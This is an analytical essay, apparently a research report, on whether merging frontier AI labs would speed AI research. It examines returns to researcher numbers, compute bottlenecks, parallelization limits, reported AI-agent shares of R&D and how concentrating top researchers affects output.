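Since the data leave λ so uncertain, forecasters mostly choose a value that seems reasonable. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which simulates how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of all work to automating all of it, used 0.7. In later informal discussions, Greenblatt put his median at about 0.55 for realistic changes in staff numbers but considered 0.4 plausible. One participant in a related discussion thought that 0.4 came from studies of software engineering, but didn't cite any.

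People attribute 0.2, one of the lowest values, to Tamay Besiroglu, who has studied the returns to AI research. According to the critic of Davidson's model, however, 0.2 came from a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that Besiroglu cited for comparison, and Besiroglu's own estimates for machine learning were 0.02 to 0.13.

| λ | Who uses or reports it | Basis | Progress when staff doubles |
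| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 to 0.13 | Besiroglu, according to a critic of Davidson's model | Data on machine learning | 1.01 to 1.09 times as fast |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves; often attributed to Besiroglu | Meta-analysis of earlier estimates | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | *GATE* | Assumed default | 1.32 |
| 0.4 to 0.55 | Greenblatt | Judgement | 1.32 to 1.46 |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | Judgement | 1.52 |
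| 0.7 | Davidson's takeoff model | Judgement, with some reference to data | 1.62 |
| 1.40 | Chan and colleagues, averaging the results of Ho and Whitfill | Fitted to paper counts | 2.64 |

The values from data are therefore at the two ends of the table, with the judgements between them. The extremes are hard to believe. At 0.02, doubling the number of researchers in the world would speed up progress by about 1%. At 1.40, splitting a lab into two equal halves that shared nothing would leave each with 38% of the original rate of progress.

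The forecasters' judgements may be more sensible, but their agreement is weak evidence because they read and cite one another, and some may have been estimating different quantities. Greenblatt wanted to know how much less useful extra people are than faster people. He suspected that the person who suggested 0.4 had also included the effect of scarce computing power, which would explain the lower number.

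### Testing the exponent at its extremes

One way to check a value of λ is to apply it to a very large change. With a λ of 0.4, 1,000 researchers make progress 1,000^0.4, or about 16, times as fast as one. The whole lab would then progress no faster than one average researcher working at 16 times normal speed. Greenblatt found this implausible. He thought somebody as good as OpenAI's best researcher might just about compete with the company at that speed, but the formula assumes average skill. With a λ of 0.2, the average researcher would need to work at only four times normal speed to match the lab.

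The same exponent looks more reasonable over a smaller range. Going from 100 researchers to 1,000 multiplies progress by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Greenblatt thought it quite believable that 1,000 people would achieve as much as 100 people working two and a half times as fast.

These two judgements can both be right if λ falls as a lab grows, as it does under Amdahl's law. The second person on a project can take over half the work or catch the first person's mistakes, while the thousandth is more likely to repeat someone else's work or wait for a result. The effect of merging three labs depends on the average λ between 1,000 and 3,000 researchers. This is probably lower than the average between one and 1,000, which is a reason to prefer values around 0.4 or 0.5 rather than 0.7, unless the merged lab is unusually good at dividing up its work.

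### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland also explored a thought experiment about labs with fewer and slower researchers. Davidson and Houlden use it as one of several ways to guess how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it.

In Greenblatt's version, NormalCorp resembles a future frontier lab, with about 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has the same total computing power, but it has only 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median, and a week to work. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers, all as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, so it gets the equivalent of 50 years of thinking time in one year.

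Greenblatt expected NormalCorp to need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he argued that AutomatedCorp should be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess was 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be hopeless but that AutomatedCorp would gain little over NormalCorp has to explain why today's labs happen to be at the point where extra labour stops being useful.

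One possible explanation is that today's labs have adapted to the staff and chips they have. SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100 chips for each employee and no established way to use them. It couldn't finish a normal large training run, which takes longer than a week. But if AI research had developed under those conditions, labs would have designed training runs to finish in a day and automated much more of their experimental work. SlowCorp would then do better, which would narrow the gap between it and NormalCorp and reduce the predicted gain for AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt replied to this kind of objection that the computing power used in AI research has already grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so the present balance between people and chips is unlikely to be special.

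Another objection is that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that somebody would have to manage them and combine their results. The critic who raised this objection preferred an estimated speed-up of 10 times to one of 20 times. Greenblatt accepted that the penalty for working in parallel might be severe, but answered that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and better. With a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is only as good as making the existing ones about five times as fast. AutomatedCorp's researchers also work 50 times as fast, and this penalty doesn't apply to that increase.

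That answer supports the case for automation but not for a merger, which doesn't make anyone think faster. Many arguments about research labour don't distinguish between the number of researchers and their speed. Chan and colleagues, for example, suggest that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Leaving computing power aside, the drop in speed would slow progress by a factor of 10, but the drop in numbers would slow it by a factor of only 3.2 if λ is 0.5.

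A version of the thought experiment that fits a merger would change only the size of the lab. A lab of 3,000 researchers would lose two-thirds of them at random, along with two-thirds of its chips, and then have time to reorganise. λ would be about 0.63 if the lab's progress halved, and about 0.32 if it fell by only 30%. People who work at the labs could probably answer this better than questions about AutomatedCorp, since most of them remember when their own lab was a third of its present size.

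### A ceiling on useful parallel work

Assuming a constant λ gives strange results when the researchers are AI systems, though it may be harmless when a lab grows by a few percent. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level without costing more to run, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million) on its present chips. At a λ of 0.5, 20 million researchers would make progress about 141 times as fast as 1,000 would, before allowing for any shortage of experiments.

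Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to such extrapolations because there is a limit to how much research effort anybody can use at any given time. His example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

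Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that helps people or AI systems divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. If a lab's tools allow it to use at most 5,000 researchers, growing from 1,000 to 3,000 helps, but growing from 5,000 to 15,000 adds nothing until the tools improve. Ho and Whitfill describe a smoother version, in which each extra researcher adds less as the lab approaches the limit, and better software raises the limit. They note that this makes the equation harder to estimate.

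More chips would not remove the ceiling on how much parallel work speeds up research, because no lab could run every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Extra chips let a lab run more series of experiments side by side, but they don't make any one series finish sooner.

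The ceiling also depends on how well researchers avoid repeating each other's work. AI agents can start with the same information and share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large, one-time rise in the ceiling when research switches from humans to AI. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. He suggests 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

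What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| Growth of parallelization technology | What happens to progress |
| --- | --- |
| At least as fast as research input | It accelerates as standard models predict |
| Slower than research input, but faster than the technological frontier | It still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
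| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may settle at a higher growth rate, but it does not keep accelerating |

A merger increases a lab's size only once, so its effect depends more on how high the ceiling is than on how fast it rises. Trammell thinks that in the past a lack of researchers usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If that is still true of frontier labs, tripling the human staff by merging three labs should help. But if each lab already runs enough AI agents to reach its ceiling, the merged lab will have more agents than it can use. The merger could still raise the ceiling a little by giving all three groups the best coordination tools any of them had built.

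Chan and colleagues cite Trammell's argument as a reason why existing models may fail when the amount of research labour is extremely large. They add that economists have tested those models only against growth of a few percent a year. They still think an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, is possible.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies a related limit, how long it takes before a better AI system helps build its successor. If each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect of the first improvement can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much research the lab does within each generation. Burtsev cites Trammell's point that limits on parallel work and coordination may slow a lab down before this limit does. Merging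 labs would shorten a generation only if pooled chips or better methods made training faster.

### An experiment that could measure it

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The problem could be to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools change that size.

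Giving every group the same starting program and the same amount of time should separate λ from β, which isn't possible with historical data. A larger group could not look worse simply because it started after others had found the easy improvements. It could still use up the easy improvements faster during the test, so the test would have to be fairly short.

Kim and colleagues fixed the total budget and Wu and colleagues fixed the size of the job, so neither experiment showed how much more research a larger group of agents could do with proportionally more resources.

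Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT's training. If most of them work without the others, different people could have found them at the same time. If many only help in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger group would have saved less time.

The NanoGPT experiment would still measure only the effect of enlarging one group. To test the effect of a merger, researchers would also need to compare a single group of, say, 300 agents with three isolated groups of 100, and count the different improvements each arrangement found.

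## How computing power limits what extra researchers add

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train models usually has to train one to find out whether it works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Running the experiments takes most of the computing power, and researchers use the results to choose which ideas to try next, so a shortage of chips slows the whole cycle.

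Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If it hires 2,000 more researchers without buying chips, each has about 33. A test that took three days now takes nine, unless the researcher tries the idea on a smaller model. The new people can fix bugs and suggest better ideas, but the lab can't run any more experiments of the same size. Merging three such labs would leave each researcher with 100 chips, if the merger pools the chips as well as the people.

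A merger might bring researchers together without pooling their companies' computing power. Google could keep its chips for its cloud business if DeepMind's researchers left for a joint project. A government could also hire researchers from several companies and leave the data centres with those companies.

AI labs appear to use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that didn't directly shape a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

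Each full-size experiment also takes a growing share of the available compute. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's experiment compute grew as fast as the world's chips and the compute needed to train its largest models grew 4.5-fold a year, it could run about 27% fewer full-size experiments each year. The training figures are uncertain after 2024 because labs have published little since then.

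### Substitutes and complements

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a lab that does the same research at the lowest cost will use more computing power per researcher. σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises.

If σ is infinite, people and chips are perfect substitutes. A certain number of hours of thought could always replace an experiment, so the lab would buy only whichever was cheaper. If σ is zero, the lab needs people and chips in fixed proportions. For example, if every researcher needs exactly 100 chips, neither researchers nor chips add anything on their own. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

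A common formula for combining compute, K, and labour, L, into research effort, F, is:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The halves mean that both inputs start out equally important, an assumption that keeps the example simple. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which is a Cobb–Douglas function. The table shows how research effort changes when a lab triples its staff, before any loss from duplication or coordination.

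| σ | Staff triples, chips unchanged | Staff and chips both triple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 3.00 |

σ matters only if a merger changes the number of chips per researcher, so it makes no difference when labs pool people and chips in the same proportions as before. Merging only the staff could do anything from doubling research effort to adding nothing, depending on σ.

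### Estimates from lab data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate of σ for frontier labs. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation they estimated headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and research compute. They then looked at how much research compute per employee rose when pay rose relative to the price of compute.

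The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. But a given amount of compute covers a smaller share of a frontier experiment every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

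The two versions differ because the same trend can be interpreted in two ways. Labs spent a falling share of their research budgets on pay and a rising share on compute. Suppose the price of compute halves, but a full-size experiment now needs six times as much of it. Each experiment then costs three times as much. A lab that spends a larger share of its budget on compute might be replacing researchers with something that has become cheaper, which would make researchers and compute substitutes. Or it might be paying more for experiments it can't do without, which would make them complements.

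Whitfill and Wu didn't settle which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. For the second version, they had only one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

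A ratio of one third is also very hard to reconcile with the Epoch AI estimate, in which experiments took nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources may define training differently. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor in every year, the estimates of σ don't change, but they could change a lot if the ratio rose or fell over time.

The first result isn't very stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 means that people and chips are slight complements, even in the version where they had been substitutes.

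Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs could randomly vary each team's staff and compute, although this would be expensive, or run the same experiment with AI agents in place of people. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If managers thought that doubling both would help far more than doubling researchers alone, a merger that combined the labs' researchers but not their chips would lose most of its benefit.

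Labs' budgets give another rough guide to what extra researchers add. If a lab buys the cheapest combination of people and chips, increasing one input by 1% raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries accounted for about a third of the cost of training models, so 1% more researchers would raise effort by about a third of 1%. If that share stayed constant, tripling the staff without adding chips would multiply research effort by 3^(1/3), or about 1.44. This estimate relies on the labs' own judgement, because their budgets reflect what they believe each input is worth.

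### What researchers said about their own projects

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five people who worked or had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, with each copy as skilled as that employee and 30 times as fast. The company would have enough extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

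The imaginary company has 900 times as much research labour, but the interviewees guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments.

If progress depends on labour raised to some power, these guesses imply a power between 0.10 and 0.44. Tripling a lab's staff without adding chips would then speed up progress by 12% to 62%. This range is probably too high for a merger that adds only staff, since the copies were faster as well as more numerous.

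The interviewees also described work that extra people could do without many extra chips. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so extra programmers could run more of them. One interviewee thought that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, was limited more by talent than by compute. People can also save compute by stopping a failing run early or noticing in advance that an experiment will answer the wrong question.

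They disagreed about how much compute choosing experiments better would save. One argued that many researchers already choose well, and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve. Another thought that a few experiments probably produce most of the value, so better choices could help a lot.

Small experiments can't replace all the large ones because some methods work only on large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A merged lab with pooled chips could test more such methods on large models.

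*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that compute and research effort grew together, so estimates of the returns to research based on historical data may include progress that wouldn't have happened without more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a lab has a lot of training compute but relatively small gains when it has little. If the estimates do overstate what researchers alone contributed, merging staff without adding compute would achieve less than they suggest.

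The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own professional contacts, and did so before AI agents did much of the coding at frontier labs. Still, the answers fit better with people and chips being complements than with Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58.

### The AI Futures Model

Eli Lifland and his colleagues built the AI Futures Model to forecast how quickly AI will automate AI research. At its centre is a formula for experiment throughput, X, which is roughly the rate at which a lab can carry out experiments:

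X = (α · (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) · (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour, both human and AI, and its exponent of about 0.5 corresponds to λ. C is experiment compute, which also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute matters relative to labour.

The last parameter, ρ (rho), determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). The modellers' median estimate for ρ is −0.155, which gives a σ of about 0.87 and makes the two slight complements. The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, to get total research effort.

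A simplified version is easier to work with. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 1, the formula becomes:

X = L^0.25 × C^0.325

The equal weights are purely an illustration and don't come from the model.

| Change | Experiments when the input doubles | Experiments when it triples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff only | 1.19 times as many | 1.32 |
| Chips only | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Staff and chips | 1.49 | 1.88 |

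In this version, a lab formed by merging three equal labs runs 88% more experiments than one of the original labs if it pools everything, but only 32% more if it pools only the people. For a tripling of staff alone, restoring the modellers' value of ρ lowers the gain only slightly, to 31%.

The value of ρ matters much more when labour grows enormously. The simplified version has no upper limit, so enough extra labour could make up for any shortage of chips. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.155, even unlimited labour could multiply throughput by only about 88. The modellers are very unsure about this limit, and one 90% interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times. They based the parameters on estimates of what people would do with, for example, ten times the compute or unlimited labour, and nobody has seen a lab in either situation.

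### When the researchers also run on chips

AI agents complicate this because they supply labour but run on chips, so a lab must divide its compute between running agents and running the experiments they design. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes these two uses of compute but leaves experiment compute out of its model. In the model, better technology lets a lab run more AI labour on the same chips and reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. The results therefore apply only if a shortage of experiments doesn't hold research back.

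In the simplified formula, if agents did all the coding, a lab would run the most experiments by using 43% of its chips for agents and 57% for experiments. Nobody outside the labs knows the real division. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what labs spend on running AI for research, but they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to a large part of the total.

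Anthropic published more detailed figures in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

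About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. If that number held day and night, their total weekly hours equaled those of 126,000 people working full time. The company had about 5,300 employees.

These numbers are self-reported, and hours are a poor measure of how much useful work the agents did. Anthropic based the 26% figure on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

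AI agents seem to speed up research much less than their number would lead one to expect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic staff who answered an earlier survey thought Claude had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that very likely an overestimate.

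The survey answer and the company's assessment could both be roughly right if experiments are the constraint. In the simplified formula, with experiment compute fixed, quadrupling labour gives only 41% more experiments, and doubling the number of experiments takes 16 times the labour. But the agents may also be doing a lot of low-value work, or people may be slowing them down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

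The AI Futures Model allows for this second kind of bottleneck by treating coding tasks as poor substitutes for one another, with a σ of about 0.33. Suppose AI could do half of coding tasks instantly and at no cost, and the human programmers all moved to the other half. Total coding labour would rise by a factor of only about 2.8, because the lab would still have to wait for people to finish their half. Under the simplified formula, the lab could then run about 30% more experiments.

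### What is left of the case for pooling people

The more work agents do, the more a merged lab gains from its chips instead of its employees. The next table divides the labour in the simplified formula between people and agents, assuming that the number of agents grows in proportion to the number of chips. When people and agents matter equally, for example, the formula raises the number of each to the power of 0.125.

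| Weight of agents in research labour | Three times the people | Three times the chips | Three times both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.88 |
| Half | 1.15 | 1.64 | 1.88 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The total gain stays the same, but the part that comes from pooling people falls to zero. A lab that mainly needs chips can also get them without merging. If its stock grew as fast as the world's, by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would triple in about eleven months. A merger would triple it immediately, which could matter a great deal in a close race but much less over a decade.

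Merging labs wouldn't necessarily relieve the shortage of human reviewers. A merged lab would have three times as many reviewers but also three times as much AI-written code to review. It would gain only if the former labs had been reviewing similar code separately, or if one of them had a better review method that the others could adopt.

Researchers do bring knowledge that saves compute. Suppose three labs merge, and a fifth of each lab's experiments are ones the other two also run. The merged lab could run each of these once instead of three times, which would free about 13% of its pooled experiment compute. The labs could save nearly as much by sharing their experiment logs without merging, although logs seldom record everything the researchers learned from an experiment.

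Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals. If so, a merger would gain little from pooling the people who mainly carry out experiments, because Claude could do that work, and more from pooling those who decide which experiments to run.

Even that advantage may not last. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison was about choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than deciding what a whole lab should work on.

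## What concentrating the best researchers adds

A merged lab would employ all the best researchers from the labs that formed it, but also all the average and weak ones. If nobody leaves, the average ability of the staff stays the same. It rises only if the lab lets weaker researchers go after the merger, or if a lab hires only the strongest people from other labs. Concentrating the best researchers can therefore speed up research either through this selection or because strong researchers can achieve more when they work with each other.

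### How much selection could gain

The value of selecting the best researchers depends on how much researchers differ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) expresses these differences as research taste, which includes setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from results. In its model, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a lab of 1,000, has a taste of 3.7.

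The model assumes that taste is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. The best share p of the staff then has an average taste, relative to the average of the whole staff, of:

Φ(s − z)/p

Here s is ln(3.7)/3.09, or about 0.42, and z is how many standard deviations above the median the best group begins. Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For the best third, z is 0.43 and the formula gives 0.497/0.333, or 1.49.

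| Group within a merged lab of 3,000 | Average taste compared with the whole staff |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1.00 |
| Best 1,000 | 1.49 |
| Best 300 | 1.95 |
| Best 100 | 2.38 |
| Everyone outside the best 1,000 | 0.75 |

The best third of the researchers have about half of the taste. Lifland later raised his estimate for the top researcher from 3.7 to 4, but this only raises the figure for the best 1,000 from 1.49 to 1.52.

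The next table shows these values multiplied by the number of experiments from the simplified formula (1.88 for three times the staff and chips, 1.43 for three times the chips alone).

| Arrangement | Taste | Experiments | Research effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One original lab | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 3,000 people choose experiments | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Only the best 1,000 stay, with all the chips | 1.49 | 1.43 | 2.13 |
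| All 3,000 stay, but the best 1,000 choose | 1.49 | 1.88 | 2.80 |

Under these assumptions, the merged lab would do better if it dismissed two-thirds of its researchers, because people with poor taste would no longer waste chips on poor experiments. It would do even better if it kept those researchers to run experiments that others had chosen.

But each lab could do the same without merging. The best third of a 1,000-person lab also have 1.49 times its average taste, so letting them choose raises that lab's effort to 1.49. The merged lab's 2.80 is again 1.88 times as much. A merger improves taste only if the number of people who set the direction stays fixed while the staff grows. The best 100 people out of 3,000 average about 22% more taste than the best 100 out of 1,000, but the single best researcher out of 3,000 would typically have only about 14% more than the best out of 1,000.

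### The influence of the people in charge

The model calculates a lab's taste as the average across its researchers. A commenter objected that top researchers probably contribute more than an average reflects, because they set directions for everybody else. In the model, the best three people in a lab of 1,000 account for only about 1% of the total taste. If one of them decides what hundreds of colleagues work on, losing that person could set the lab back by far more than 1%.

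The modellers replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much computing power each person or AI system can use for experiments, which they thought would be complicated. They also noted that the model doesn't capture how human and AI taste might complement each other.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier forecast by two of the modellers, implies that top people matter much more than the average suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, and better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25.

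They then assumed that a real company, with its mix of abilities, is halfway between the two in multiplicative terms, so it would be 2.5 times as fast as an all-median company, and an all-best company would be 2.5 times as fast as the real one. Splitting the 3.25 in the same way would make a real company about 1.8 times as good at choosing experiments as an all-median one, while the average in the newer model makes it only 1.09 times as good. The forecasters' earlier judgement therefore fits the commenter's objection better than their later formula does.

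Neither number has much data behind it. Another survey, with 12 responses, supports the lognormal shape. The modellers compared how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with how much it rises between the median and the top. The ratio would be 1 if taste were exactly lognormal. The median ratio was 1.01 when respondents considered 1,000 researchers and 0.95 when they considered 100. The modellers advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". All these respondents were guessing about an imaginary company, and people may credit a famous colleague with a whole team's ideas.

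Taste may also depend on where a researcher works. Another commenter described it as rules of thumb that researchers learn from past experiments and that go out of date as the field moves on. If so, a merged lab could improve everyone's taste by letting them see three labs' failed experiments. It could also harm its best researchers' taste by promoting them to jobs in which they rarely look at results.

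### Whether strong researchers are worth more together

So far, each researcher's contribution has been independent of their colleagues' ability. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a model in which it isn't. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked. If a product needs n tasks and one person does each, its value is:

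n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the output per task when everybody works perfectly. Each q, between 0 and 1, measures how well one person does their task. This version leaves out capital. Because the q's multiply, improving one person's work raises output more when everyone else's work is already good.

Suppose a lab has two researchers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.6, and divides them into pairs. The table compares Kremer's rule with two alternatives, leaving out n and B because they are the same for every pair.

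| What determines a pair's output | Strong with strong, weak with weak | Two mixed pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product of their abilities | 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 | 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 |
| Their average ability | 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50 |
| The better member's ability | 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50 | 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 |

Under Kremer's rule, putting the strong people together raises output by 8%. The gain grows quickly with the number of tasks. In teams of ten with the same two levels of ability, combined output would be almost four times as large. But if the best member's idea determines what a team achieves, the lab should spread its strong people out.

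AI research probably involves both kinds of work. A large training run resembles Kremer's model because an error in the data, code or hardware can spoil the whole run. Looking for a new method is more like the last row, since one person's good idea can make up for several colleagues' bad ones.

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents to test which kind of average of team members' individual citation indices best predicts the citations of their joint work. They estimated each person's index by following that person through different collaborations. Teams had a substantial advantage over people working alone, but it shrank as the gap between members' indices grew. The best predictor was typically close to the harmonic mean, n/(1/a₁ + … + 1/aₙ), where each a is one member's index.

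The harmonic mean gives more weight to weaker members. For two people with indices of 10 and 2, the ordinary average is 6 but the harmonic mean is only 3.3. If two 10s worked together and two 2s worked together, the pairs' scores would total 12, while two mixed pairs would total 6.7. The gap is smaller in the example with abilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so putting the strong people together would raise the total by only about 4%.

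These results support Kremer's view that strong people are worth more when they work together, but they don't prove that weak members hold teams back. A professor may put less effort into a paper with a student than into one with another professor, and readers may cite it less because they don't know the student. Most of the teams were also small, and a rule that fits four authors may not apply to a lab of 3,000, where one weak researcher can't spoil everybody's work.

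If the rule did apply to large teams within a lab, selecting the best third from the lognormal distribution above would multiply taste by about 1.7 instead of 1.5. Pooling researchers across labs would still add little, because each of the three labs can already put its own strong people on the same team. The exception is work that needs a rare combination of specialists who happen to work for different labs, such as the only two people who know how to fix a certain kind of training failure.

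### What happens when star researchers disappear

Strong researchers tend to choose strong collaborators, so it is hard to tell how much they improve each other's work. To separate the two effects, some economists have studied events that changed who people worked with for reasons unrelated to their ability.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent academic life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% compared with that of collaborators of similar scientists who lived, and it didn't recover. If a star had 40 active collaborators of equal productivity, this would be like losing the work of two or three people, on top of the star's own. The loss depended mainly on how closely collaborators' topics matched the star's, and much less on whether they worked in the same place.

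Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the effect on whole fields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* After a star died, former collaborators published less in the star's area, but outsiders published roughly 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living star. A lab that lets its most admired researchers set its direction may therefore gain from their advice but miss ideas that others hold back.

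In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed more than 1,000 academics because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome. Some departments, such as mathematics at Göttingen, lost more than half their professors, while others lost none. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) used data from 1925 to 1938 to compare the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. It found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even very eminent ones, made the remaining professors less productive.

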